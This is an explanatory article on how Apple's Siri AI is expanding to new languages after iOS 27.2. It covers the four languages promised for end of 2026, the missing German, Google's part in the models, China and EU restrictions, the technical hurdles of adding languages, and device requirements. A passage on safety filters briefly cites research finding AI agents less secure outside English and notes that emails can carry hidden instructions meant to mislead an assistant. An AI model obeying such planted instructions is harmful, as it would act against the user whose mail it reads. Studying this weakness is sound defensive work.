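# Siri AI's language rollout after iOS 27.2: the four languages promised for 2026, and why German is missing

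## What Siri AI is and how it reached users in 2026

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Siri, the assistant that has come with Apple's phones since 2011. People speak or type to it, and it answers questions, finds things on the device and carries out tasks in apps. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026, released it in English on 14 September and added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October. Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese are due by the end of the year, but German has no release date.

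Siri AI requires both a supported language and a recent enough device. In the European Union, Apple also withholds it from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. The dispute became public with Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). Where Siri AI is unavailable, the older Siri remains. On 6 December 2026, Apple was still testing iOS 27.3, the iPhone update that carries the four promised languages.

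### What it does that the older Siri did not

The older Siri was dependable for little beyond setting timers, according to PhoneArena's *Apple is reportedly slipping a quiet warning into your iPhone about Siri* (2026). Its abilities also differed between Apple products, a long-standing complaint that 9to5Mac's *Apple just said the thing about Siri that we've long wanted* attributes to how Apple had built Siri. Apple designed Siri AI to work the same way on all its products.

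The biggest change is what Apple calls personal context, which lets Siri AI search the user's messages, mail and photos for an answer. Apple (2026) gives the examples of a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also search other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight, Apple's search system.

Siri AI can also work with what is on the screen. Someone looking at a sports team's website can ask it to add the upcoming home games to their calendar. It can also act inside apps, such as by drafting an email from scratch or editing and sharing a set of photos. For questions that don't involve the user's own data, such as when and where to see the next solar eclipse, it writes an answer using current information from the web.

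Users can ask follow-up questions about almost any answer. A new Siri app saves these conversations and syncs them through iCloud, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone. Siri AI also writes and revises text nearly anywhere the user types. In Mail and Messages, it can imitate how the user usually writes to a given recipient, including punctuation.

### One request, step by step

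MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reproduces Apple's release text of 14 September, which includes an example that uses most of the system. A user whose relative is coming to visit asks Siri what the relative suggested doing. Siri answers that it was baking a family recipe, and the user asks it to add the ingredients to a shopping list.

Users can speak or type a request. On an iPhone, they say "Hey Siri", press the side button or swipe down from the Dynamic Island, the cut-out at the top of the screen. On an iPad or a Mac, they can also enter the request in Spotlight.

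Software that Apple calls the system orchestrator then sends each request to a suitable AI model, on the device or on a server, depending on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) summarises how Apple executives explained the orchestrator to journalists on the day of the announcement. It finds personal context through the Spotlight index, a searchable record of the user's content. Here it finds the message in which the relative mentioned baking, and then an older email with the cooking instructions. A question about current events would instead go to a World Knowledge Service that Apple has been developing for several years.

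A language model has to interpret this material and write the reply. Finally, Siri AI uses a component called App Toolbox to add the ingredients to a grocery list in the Reminders app.

According to Apple, the index and the toolbox work entirely on the device. Requests that need a larger model go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system. Apple promises that this system neither stores users' personal data nor lets anyone see it, including Apple, which implies that some personal data does leave the device. Apple says that outside experts can check this promise.

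Siri AI uses five models, the third generation of Apple Foundation Models. The sizes below are in parameters, the numerical values set during training.

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | The standard on-device model, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's more powerful devices | More expressive voices and more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
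| AFM 3 Cloud | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's own chips | The bulk of server work |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that call on several tools |

A 20-billion-parameter model would normally be too big for a phone's working memory. In an article on its machine-learning site, Apple says it keeps the whole model in flash storage, the slower memory that also holds photos and apps. When a request arrives, a small part of the model selects and loads only the sections needed for it, so 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at once.

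The same article compares the new models with those of 2025. Apple's in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers on 64.7 percent of prompts and its predecessor's on 8.7 percent. The margin was narrower for the small on-device model, at 45.6 percent to 23.3 percent. Apple's tests don't measure how well Siri AI as a whole performs tasks such as finding the right email.

### Google's part in the models

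Apple and Google have described Google's contribution in more than one way. In a joint statement with Apple on 12 January, Google (2026) announced a multi-year collaboration under which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini is Google's family of AI models, and also the name of its assistant app. In its June announcement of the new Apple Intelligence features, Apple (2026) used looser wording, calling the models custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models.

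Apple gave more detail at the June briefing, where Amar Subramanya, its vice-president for AI, told journalists that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. MacRumors identifies this as distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said Apple does not use the models that Google deploys to its own customers, the code of the Gemini app, or Google Search as the foundation of Siri AI's knowledge.

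Apple depends on Google to host the fifth model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple wanted Nvidia's latest chips and uses them in Google's data centres, on condition that the hardware cannot read what Apple's servers are handling. Subramanya rated the model similar in quality to the leading Gemini models. It is less clear how much Gemini was used in its training, since the remark about Gemini outputs concerned the other four models.

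Apple also did much of the early, large-scale training on cloud TPUs, which are Google-designed chips. In its article, Apple says that all the models grew from a common initial foundation but doesn't say where that foundation came from. This leaves unexplained the difference between the January wording, "based on" Gemini, and the June wording, "refined using outputs" from Gemini. It is safe to say that Google supplied training material and computing power, but it would be wrong to call Siri AI a version of Google's assistant.

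### How Siri AI relates to Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for its AI features, which include photo editing, image generation, translation and tools for organising tabs in the Safari browser. *WWDC26* (2026), Apple's overview of the announcements at its June developer conference, describes Apple Intelligence as the technology that powers Siri AI. Siri AI is thus one of these features and runs on the same models and servers as the others.

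Apple Intelligence and Siri AI support different languages, which easily causes confusion. In June Apple listed 16 languages for Apple Intelligence, including German. Siri AI supported one language in September and has supported six since 26 October. Someone whose Mac is set to German can therefore use Apple Intelligence to some extent but still has the older Siri.

"To some extent" is needed because not every feature is available in every language on the longer list. Apple restricted several of the new features to English at first, including Call Context, which brings up information such as a booking number when the user phones an airline, and suggestions in Mail and Messages. Being on the Apple Intelligence list has never guaranteed that a language gets every feature, and Siri AI is the largest exception.

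### Why Apple still calls it a beta

A beta is usually a test version of software, released to developers and volunteers before the public. iOS 27 left beta on 14 September, but Siri AI, which came with it, kept the beta label. Millions of people may now have a beta feature inside finished software.

In May, MacRumors' *iOS 27's Biggest New Feature Has 'Beta' Label* (2026) relayed a report by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg that Apple was already using the beta label in internal versions of iOS 27. MacRumors took the label as a notice to customers that the overhaul was essentially unfinished after more than two years of work. Apple used the label in its June announcement without giving a reason, and in September it confirmed that the label would stay at the public release, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026).

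Early use supports the view that Siri AI is "unfinished". Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* found that it picked up delivery messages only from Apple's Mail app and missed those in Gmail. Siri AI can also take several days after the upgrade to index everything on a phone, and its searches of personal data are incomplete until then. At the September release, Apple was still promising that Siri AI would "soon" be able to draft an email in Microsoft Outlook or search for homework in the note-taking app Notability.

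Server capacity may be another reason for caution. Users at first had to join a waiting list, as AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) describes. Apple had also used a waiting list during the summer's test releases, reportedly to work out how many servers it would need for requests that a device cannot handle alone. That explanation comes from PhoneArena's *Don't expect instant access to Siri AI when stable iOS 27 drops*, not from Apple.

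Apple also released the original Siri as a beta, in 2011, and dropped the label two years later with iOS 7. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, but it shows that Apple is willing to leave the label on a product it advertises and sells. The label has not delayed new languages either. The five that arrived in October are also in beta, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Adds Five Languages to Siri AI Beta Through 27.2 Updates* (2026).

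### From the June announcement to the October languages

Apple first showed a more personal Siri in June 2024 but failed to deliver it, which is why Axios titled its 2026 article *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late*. The announcement on 8 June 2026 was Apple's second attempt. Developers could test Siri AI the same day, except on the Apple Watch, and Apple planned a public test for July. Apple said only that Siri AI would arrive "later this year" for devices set to English and that other languages would follow quickly.

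Apple gave a timetable on 9 September, the day it introduced the iPhone 18 Pro. Lilian Rincon, the company's vice-president of AI product marketing, said that Siri AI would arrive in English with iOS 27 on 14 September and in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. 9to5Mac reported that Rincon also confirmed usage limits for some features.

Apple kept to both dates. It released the English version on 14 September and gave developers the first test release of iOS 27.2 two days later. Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* that the test release already contained new languages for Siri AI. Apple must have been well into the work on them before the English version reached the public, and what remained was 40 days of testing.

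The 27.2 updates came out on 26 October with all five languages. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Apple also promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

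## The four languages promised for the end of 2026

Apple promised the four languages in its notice of 26 October, *Siri AI is available in more languages starting today*. Tsai reproduces the wording: "Chinese (Traditional), Norwegian, Turkish, and Vietnamese coming by the end of the year".

That sets a deadline of 31 December, but the sentence doesn't include German, a software version or any country. The lack of named countries matters because Apple can support a language and still withhold Siri AI from places where people speak it. French has been supported since October, yet iPhones in France still have the older Siri.

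Only Traditional Chinese is due to join Siri AI this year. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau mainly use Traditional characters, while mainland China and Singapore use Simplified ones. Apple counts the two as separate languages and gives each an entry in the list of Apple Intelligence languages it published in June (Apple, 2026). A headline with just "Chinese" wrongly suggests that Siri AI is about to reach the mainland's 1.4 billion people. The Chinese portal Sina specified Traditional Chinese in its headline, *Siri AI新增五国语言支持，年底将支持繁体中文* (新浪网, 2026), which ends with the words "will support Traditional Chinese by year-end".

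### iOS 27.3 in testing

Apple released the first developer beta of iOS 27.3 on 3 November, eight days after the notice, as Hardy reported in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (2026). The beta already included all four languages. 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3扩展Siri AI* (2026), which relays MacRumors' account of the beta, puts the new total at ten: English, the five languages from October and these four.

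The second beta followed in mid-November, and the third, build 24C5058a, on 30 November. MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) still lists the four languages among the update's features. The public version of this beta came out a day later, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026).

Apple sometimes removes a feature during testing. It tested a redesigned Health app in the test releases of iOS 27.2, withdrew it before the public release and brought it back in 27.3. Apple has not removed any of the four languages, and by the third test release it was mostly fixing bugs. In the second test release, one of those bugs let Siri AI show material that an app had marked as locked without asking for Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode first.

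iOS 27.3 had not come out by 6 December, and Apple had given no date more exact than "December". Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) estimated a release between 11 and 14 December, because the equivalent updates of the past three years all came out on 11 or 12 December. The pace of the previous update points the same way. Apple tested iOS 27.2 for 40 days, and 40 days from 3 November is 13 December.

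On 7 December Apple sent developers the iOS 27.3 release candidate, which MacRumors' *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates* (2026) describes as the final version unless testers find more bugs. In *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate* (2026), van Genabith of the German site Apfelpage expected the public release the following week, the week of 14 December. Apple would then keep its promise with about two weeks to spare.

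### The report that listed German

On 3 November, the Hungarian site iTouch.hu reported that the first test release of iOS 27.3 added four different languages: German, Italian, Dutch and Russian. Its article, *Új nyelvekkel bővült a Siri AI az iOS 27.3-ban* (2026), credits 9to5Mac as its source and gives the correct total of ten languages.

The four names are wrong. MacRumors lists the new languages in the same test release as Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which are the four Apple had promised a week earlier. MacDailyNews lists the same four for the third test release. Russian would be an especially odd addition because it isn't among the 16 languages of Apple Intelligence, on which Siri AI depends. The German site mobiFlip reported on 1 December, in *Apple iOS 27.3* (2026), that the new languages did not include German and that there was still no news about the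 EU.

### What changes for speakers of the four languages

The four languages have very different numbers of speakers. The figures below are rounded, and those for Turkish and Vietnamese depend on how one counts second-language speakers.

| Language | Where most of its users live | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau | 31 million residents |
| Norwegian | Norway | 5 million speakers |
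| Turkish | Turkey, with large communities in Germany and elsewhere in Europe | 80 to 90 million speakers |
| Vietnamese | Vietnam, with a large community in the United States | 85 to 95 million speakers |

All four are already Apple Intelligence languages, so the people who use them lack only Siri AI. To use it before 27.3, they have to set both the device and Siri to one of the six languages Siri AI supports. Someone who uses their phone in Vietnamese, for example, would have to switch the whole phone to another language.

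They will also start with a more capable Siri AI than English speakers had in September. With 27.3, Apple is adding actions in 15 of its own apps. Siri AI can unsubscribe the user from a mailing list, schedule a message, close duplicate browser tabs or delete files that nobody has opened for a while. It can also read health data with permission and answer questions about a whole web page, not just the part on the screen. Apple hasn't promised that every action will work in every language at launch.

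The same update tightens daily limits on features that run on Apple's servers, with higher limits for people who pay for at least 200 gigabytes of iCloud storage. Van Genabith calls the limits opaque and reports that some testers reached theirs after a few fairly simple requests. New users may therefore reach a limit while still learning what Siri AI can do.

### Turkish and Vietnamese

Turkish and Vietnamese are the simpler cases because Turkey and Vietnam are outside the EU, so the DMA dispute doesn't affect iPhones there. Vietnamese speakers in the United States could already use Siri AI in English, and the update means they no longer have to switch languages.

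In Germany, Siri AI is blocked on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in every language, but not on the Mac. After the update, a Turkish speaker in Berlin should be able to use Siri AI on a Mac set to Turkish, while a Mac set to German will still have the older Siri.

### Norwegian, and whether iPhones in Norway are blocked

Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Many EU rules apply there too, so Apple's block might as well.

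Apple's wording suggests that the EU restriction doesn't apply to Norway. In its October notice, Apple describes Siri AI as "currently unavailable in the EU", and that sentence doesn't mention Norway or the EEA.

The law supports the same reading. A new EU law binds Norway only after the EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three other countries are represented, adds it to the EEA Agreement. In early 2025, more than two years after the DMA entered into force in the EU, the committee had not yet added it. And when the DMA forced Apple to allow rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, Apple did so in the EU's member states but not in Norway.

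Apple's choice of Norwegian is further evidence that it plans to bring Siri AI to iPhones in Norway. Nearly all Norwegian speakers live there, so if Apple meant to keep Siri AI off iPhones in the country, it would be doing a lot of work mainly for Norway's Mac owners, who are a small audience.

Siri AI in Norwegian will therefore very probably run on iPhones in Norway once 27.3 is out. This is an inference, since Apple's notice doesn't name the country. But if the DMA becomes part of the EEA Agreement and Norway puts it into national law, Apple will have the same duties there as in the EU, and the same reason to withhold Siri AI if the dispute is still going on.

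### Traditional Chinese in Taiwan and Hong Kong

Neither the DMA nor mainland China's approval rules for AI models apply in Taiwan or Hong Kong. A recent enough device set to Traditional Chinese should therefore be able to run Siri AI there after the update. Apple Intelligence expanded in a similar way a year earlier. On 4 November 2025, Apple (2025) announced on its Hong Kong site that those features were available in Traditional Chinese, one of eight languages it added at the time.

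Apple has specified only the written form, Traditional Chinese, so it's unclear whether Siri AI will understand spoken Cantonese from the start. Most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin and most in Hong Kong speak Cantonese, two forms of Chinese whose speakers cannot readily understand each other. The older Siri offers them as separate choices.

### Mainland China

Users in mainland China can't use Siri AI because it doesn't support Simplified Chinese, which is not among the ten languages, and because Apple doesn't offer it there. Adding the language would not be enough. Apple Intelligence already supported Simplified Chinese in September, when 9to5Mac listed its 16 languages, but it was still unavailable in China.

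iOS 27.3 will change that for Apple Intelligence, though not for Siri AI. The approvals took more than two years. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple had to find Chinese partners, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), which summarises reports by Bloomberg and the *South China Morning Post*. Regulators cleared Apple Intelligence in July, as Pandey reported in *Apple clears biggest hurdle to bringing Apple Intelligence to China* (2026), but Apple needed further permission before it could offer the features to consumers. By mid-October, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued permits to put two families of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, on iPhones. The government must also approve later updates to the models.

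Apple announced on 31 October that it planned to launch the features in December, according to *苹果国行Apple智能开放测试，计划12月随iOS 27.3正式版推出* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Developers in China could try them from 4 November, local time. For now, the features are only available on the iPhone, and they will come to other Apple devices once Apple has the necessary approvals.

The Chinese news site ifeng described the first features in *iOS 27.3测试版上线，国行iPhone可体验苹果智能* (2026). The table combines ifeng's list with the omissions Bloomberg reported in October, before Apple's announcement.

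| Area | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Typed requests, better understanding of hesitant speech and follow-up questions, and the option of passing a request to Qwen | Siri AI and the new Siri app |
| Writing | Rewriting, proofreading and summaries, plus new text written by Qwen | Some text generation, according to the October report |
| Pictures | Removing objects from photos, searching photos by description, and Genmoji, which makes custom emoji | The newer version of Genmoji, and Image Playground, Apple's image generator |
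| Translation | Messages, phone and FaceTime calls, and face-to-face conversation through some AirPods | |
| Mail and notifications | Summaries, suggested replies and sorting by priority | |

Apple Intelligence users elsewhere already had most of this before June 2026. It includes none of the new generation of features that Apple announced that month.

Siri can hand users' questions about a photo, a PDF or a presentation to Qwen, another company's chatbot. In *Qwen-Chatbot*, Hüber compares this with the ChatGPT link that Apple introduced elsewhere in 2024. Neither arrangement gives Siri the personal context of Siri AI or its ability to act inside apps, so Qwen is not a substitute for Siri AI.

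Qureshi, in *Apple Intelligence Is Finally Coming to China in iOS 27.3* (2026), attributes Siri AI's omission to regulatory hurdles for functions that rely on Google models. This is consistent with Apple's disclosures about Google's role in training and hosting the models. To offer Siri AI in China, Apple would probably have to replace at least the Google-hosted model and get the replacement approved.

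There are signs that Apple is working on bringing Siri AI to mainland China. Hüber mentions reports from August that Apple had trained its own large language model specifically for China, although the model's purpose is unknown. On 7 November a leaker who posts as itspdfu reported that the first test release of iOS 27.3 contained feature flags for the mainland launch, which are switches that let developers turn unfinished functions on and off. 新浪网's *国行Siri AI新线索* (2026) relayed the claim. If the report is right, Apple has begun the engineering, but the flags don't indicate when regulators will let Apple turn Siri AI on there.

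## What it takes to add a language to Siri AI

Apple's language models work in many more languages than Siri AI does. Before Apple presented its current models in June 2026, its graders compared them with the previous generation in 25 languages. Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages, and Siri AI supports six so far. The 25 included German, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese, so Apple already had models that could handle text in these languages before it released Siri AI to the public in English.

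Siri AI has to recognise speech, work out which action the user wants, find the right person or appointment in the user's data, screen out harmful requests and answer aloud. Errors add up across these steps. If five steps each worked 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, a request would succeed only 77 percent of the time.

### Recognising speech and answering aloud

Speech recognition turns sound into text. For German, it has to handle background noise, hesitation, and speakers from Hamburg, Vienna and Zurich, who pronounce the same words differently. Names are especially hard because those in a user's contacts may come from several languages, and some may not have appeared in the training data.

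To turn text into speech, the synthetic voice must pronounce names, place stress correctly, and expand abbreviations and numbers. A German voice, for example, reads "21" as "einundzwanzig", literally "one-and-twenty".

In Apple's own tests, listeners gave Siri's new voices 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.87 for the existing ones. Graders preferred the new dictation in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the old in 17.6 percent. Apple doesn't break down either result by language, so the voices or dictation could be good in English but weak in Turkish without these figures showing it.

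Voices may also need separate work for each locale (a language as used in one country or region). *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), an inventory of the AI models on an iPhone running iOS 26.1, lists text-to-speech models for four locales. That phone ran the previous year's software, and Apple hasn't said how many locales the new voices cover.

### Tokens and training data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains few fragments that suit a language, the model has to split that language's words into many small pieces. The same request then takes more computing and fills more of the limited space the model has for text it can consider at once.

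*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) is the fullest account of how Apple adds languages to its models. The technical report came out almost a year before Apple announced Siri AI and describes the previous generation of models, so its figures show Apple's methods but not the current state of Siri AI. To support new languages in those earlier models, Apple enlarged the vocabulary from 100,000 tokens to 150,000.

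Apple hasn't given the vocabulary size of its current models. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) measured the larger on-device model without opening its files and found that it uses the 262,144-token vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

The model also needs enough text in each language. For its 2025 models, Apple raised the weight of multilingual data from 8 percent to 30 percent in a later stage of training. This worked as well for the other languages as using 30 percent throughout, with less risk to the model's English. Some of the added text was machine-translated. Apple also adjusted how often each language appeared in training, because a model learns too little of a language with little text if it appears rarely, but starts to memorise the few available texts if they are repeated too often.

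Apple then trained on example requests and on people's preferences between answers, using four times as much English as all other languages combined. Split evenly, the other 15 languages would each make up little more than 1 percent of the total. Apple added languages in phases so that new ones would not make the existing ones worse.

Apple's 2025 models still scored lower outside English. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the on-device model scored 67.9 percent in English and 60.6 percent on the multilingual version. The server model scored 80.2 and 74.6 percent. The multilingual scores are averages, so they don't show which languages scored lowest.

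### Matching requests to actions and data

To move an appointment, the model has to produce a tool call, a structured instruction that names a function and supplies its values, such as the appointment and its new time. In 2025 Apple collected training examples of tool calls by having people give a model tasks in a test environment and correct its mistakes step by step. It also gave app developers a way to force tool calls into a valid form, which prevents the model from inventing functions, though a valid call can still move the wrong appointment.

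Some errors arise only when more than one language is involved. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies "argument language mismatch", in which a model produces a value in the wrong language. For example, it might translate a Turkish calendar title into English and then search the calendar for words that aren't there.

Other companies' apps make this harder because their developers may describe the apps' actions in different languages. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested this with Southeast Asian languages. The average success rate fell from 68 percent when all tool descriptions were in English to 55 percent when they were in a mix of five languages.

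Training on examples in many languages helps a model find the right tools for non-English requests. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), a small open model gained 42.0 points on this task after multilingual training, 19.4 more than after training on English examples alone.

Such examples have long been scarce. *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of a million voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, cited a lack of realistic, natural examples as one reason assistants supported so few languages. Translating English examples only partly solves the problem. When Apple evaluated its 2025 models, its graders found translated prompts unnatural, so it collected hundreds of new ones from native speakers of each language.

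### Safety filters and native testers

A filter that catches an insult in English may miss it in Vietnamese, or block a harmless word that resembles one. Apple trained its 2025 filters on data in each language and had people look for risks specific to each locale. Apple's list of sensitive content had 58 subcategories, including slurs and political controversies. The current models also have language-specific filters.

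Security needs separate testing too. *MAPS* (2026) translated 805 tasks for AI agents into 11 languages and found that the agents were less capable and less secure outside English. This matters for an assistant that reads email, because a message can contain hidden instructions meant to mislead it.

Native speakers also judge whether answers sound right. In 2025 Apple's graders could flag unnatural phrases and words that didn't suit the locale, such as "soccer" in an answer for a British user. They repeated most of the US English tests for each locale, leaving out subjects such as mathematics, where the locale makes no difference.

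For the 2026 models, Apple reports results for four groups of locales. German is in a group with seven other languages, including French and Japanese, while Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese are grouped with Danish, Dutch and Swedish. The server model beat its predecessor by a similar margin in every group. That comparison measures progress since 2025, so a language could have improved a lot and still be well behind English.

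### One request in Turkish and German

In this hypothetical example, a user wants to find a message from a friend called Ayşe and move a dentist's appointment to an earlier time, Thursday at half past two.

In Turkish, the user might say, "Ayşe'nin mesajını bul, dişçi randevumu perşembe iki buçuğa al," and in German, "Such die Nachricht von Ayşe heraus und zieh meinen Zahnarzttermin auf Donnerstag halb drei vor."

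| Step | What could go wrong in Turkish | What could go wrong in German |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | "Ayşe'nin" (Ayşe's) sounds the same as "Ayşen'in" (Ayşen's), and both are women's names | If the user pauses before the last word, "vor", Siri may stop listening too soon |
| Splitting into tokens | "Buçuğa" is "buçuk" (half) with an ending that also changes its last consonant | "Zahnarzttermin" is a single word made from those for tooth, doctor and appointment |
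| Finding the message | Siri must remove the ending "-nin" to find Ayşe in the contacts | Speech recognition may write an unfamiliar Turkish name as a German one |
| Finding the appointment | The calendar may use "diş hekimi", a more formal term for a dentist | The calendar entry may read only "Zahnarzt" |
| Choosing the action | "Al" usually means "take" or "buy", but here it means "move" | "Zieh" means "pull", and only "vor" turns it into "bring forward" |
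| Setting the time | Siri must recognise "iki buçuğa" as 2:30 despite the ending | "Halb drei", literally "half three", means 2:30, not 3:30 |
| Answering aloud | The ending Siri adds to a name depends on how the name sounds | A German voice may mispronounce "Ayşe" |

A good language model can handle most of this grammar in writing. The harder problems come from passing information between steps. If speech recognition writes "Ayşen", the language model may search for the wrong person without any sign of a mistake. To catch the error, it would need to check the contacts and find that only Ayşe is there.

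The user will notice if Siri can't find a message, but may not notice that it scheduled an appointment for the wrong time until it is too late. German verbs that split in two can make such mistakes worse. "Sag den Termin zu" accepts an appointment and "sag den Termin ab" cancels it, so getting one short word wrong reverses the request.

### How well AI models perform outside English

No public test compares Siri AI across languages. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other companies' models on similar tasks.

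*MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on written versions of voice-assistant requests in 52 languages. For each request, the models had to choose among 55 functions, such as setting an alarm or sending an email, and fill in the values. The best model at choosing the function was right 86.6 percent of the time on average. The best model at getting both the function and the values right averaged 34 percent, ranging from 57 percent in English to 7 percent in Amharic. Models did comparatively well in German and other Germanic languages.

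These scores understate how well the models would do in practice. Only exact matches counted as correct, and one model's average rose from 24 to 43 percent when its instructions were clearer and included an example. The newest model tested also dates from April 2025. The gap between choosing a function and completing the call is still informative, because completing the call includes filling in names, dates and other details.

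Newer models show smaller differences between languages. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 699 tasks, including travel planning and shopping, in 23 languages. It grouped the languages by how much training material is available. The table shows the average percentage of tasks each model completed in a single attempt.

| Model | Most material (such as English, French and Japanese) | Medium (such as Turkish, Vietnamese and Korean) | Least (such as Khmer and Tamil) |
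|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 |

The group with Turkish and Vietnamese is at most 3.5 points behind the first. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, since this group's translations received slightly lower quality scores. The test doesn't include German or Norwegian, and it uses only written text.

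Kuang and colleagues also checked whether the models kept to the user's language. In the medium group, they stayed in it throughout the task in 85 to 91 percent of attempts, depending on the model. When they switched, it was nearly always to English. This would be more disruptive in a spoken assistant, where a Turkish voice might have to read out an English sentence.

One possible shortcut is to translate every request into English and the answer back. In *Lost in Execution* (2026), Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues tried this and similar fixes in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. The fixes reduced some errors but did not consistently bring results up to the English level. In many of the failures, the model had correctly identified what the user wanted.

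The language model itself is probably no longer the main obstacle for Turkish and Vietnamese. Speech, personal data and testing in each locale may require more work, but these studies don't measure them. The studies also don't show that technical difficulty explains the absence of German.

### What Apple has not published

Apple has not published the quality threshold a language must meet before it is released in Siri AI. It has not said what share of words Siri AI must recognise correctly, how many requests it must complete or how native speakers must rate it. It also has not said whether every language must meet the same threshold.

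In June, Apple promised updated benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer". In late October, Simon still had to assemble a basic description of the on-device model from Apple's brief statements and outside measurements. Without a threshold or results for each language, people outside Apple can't tell whether a missing language has failed its tests, is still being prepared, or is ready but delayed for another reason.

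## Which devices, countries and settings can run Siri AI

Siri AI runs only if five conditions hold; otherwise, the user keeps the older Siri. The device must be recent enough and have the right software update. The user must be at least 13 and have set both the device and Siri to the same supported language. Apple must also offer Siri AI on that kind of device in the user's country.

### Hardware and software

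In June Apple gave a single hardware list for Siri AI and Apple Intelligence. Apple has since added newer products to the list on its support site, including its folding phone, the iPhone Duo. The last column shows which devices can also run the larger on-device model.

| Product | Models that qualify | Models with the larger on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, iPhone 16 and later, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo | iPhone 17 Pro models and later, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo |
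| iPad | Models with an M1 chip or later, iPad mini with an A17 Pro or A20 Pro | M4 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | Models with an M1 chip or later, MacBook Neo | M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | The M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 and later, Ultra 2 and later, SE 3, each paired with a qualifying iPhone | None |

A device's age doesn't reliably predict whether it can run Siri AI. A 2020 Mac with an M1 chip can, but a standard iPhone 15 from 2023 can't. The M1 Mac lacks the more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, which need the larger model. According to Apple's Irish site, the better dictation is also limited to English, so it isn't available in German even on the newest iPhone.

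Apple Intelligence needs up to 8 GB of storage on most devices, up to 14 GB on those with the larger model and up to 1.5 GB on a watch. It may temporarily need more after an update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones.

Siri AI requires software version 27.0 for English, 27.2 for the five languages added in October, and 27.3 for the four promised for the end of the year.

### Language and age

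The device language and the Siri language must match. Someone who keeps a Mac in German and changes only Siri to English won't get Siri AI. Apple warns that the Apple Intelligence features they already had can also become unavailable until the new Siri language has downloaded and matches the device language.

Apple's list names languages without their regional variants. Blake (2026), in *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*, pointed out that the October notice listed only "French" and didn't mention Canadian French. It is also unclear whether Swiss French is included.

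Apple Intelligence supports fewer languages on Vision Pro than on the iPhone or the Mac. Portuguese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese are missing, so Siri AI may not work in those languages on the headset, even though Apple supports or has promised them on other devices.

Apple excludes children under 13 from Siri AI. Its usage terms allow it to set different age limits in different regions, so 13 may not be the minimum everywhere.

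### How Apple decides that an iPhone is in the EU

On its support site, Apple refers to "users based in the EU" without defining "based". The clearest rule dates from 2024, when Apple was withholding all of Apple Intelligence from iPhones and iPads in the EU. A reply to SashaTheSmasher (2024) in the Apple support forum thread *Apple Intelligence regional restrictions* quotes the rule, under which Apple Intelligence was off only if the user was physically in the EU and their Apple Account was also set to an EU country. People with EU accounts could use it while travelling outside the EU.

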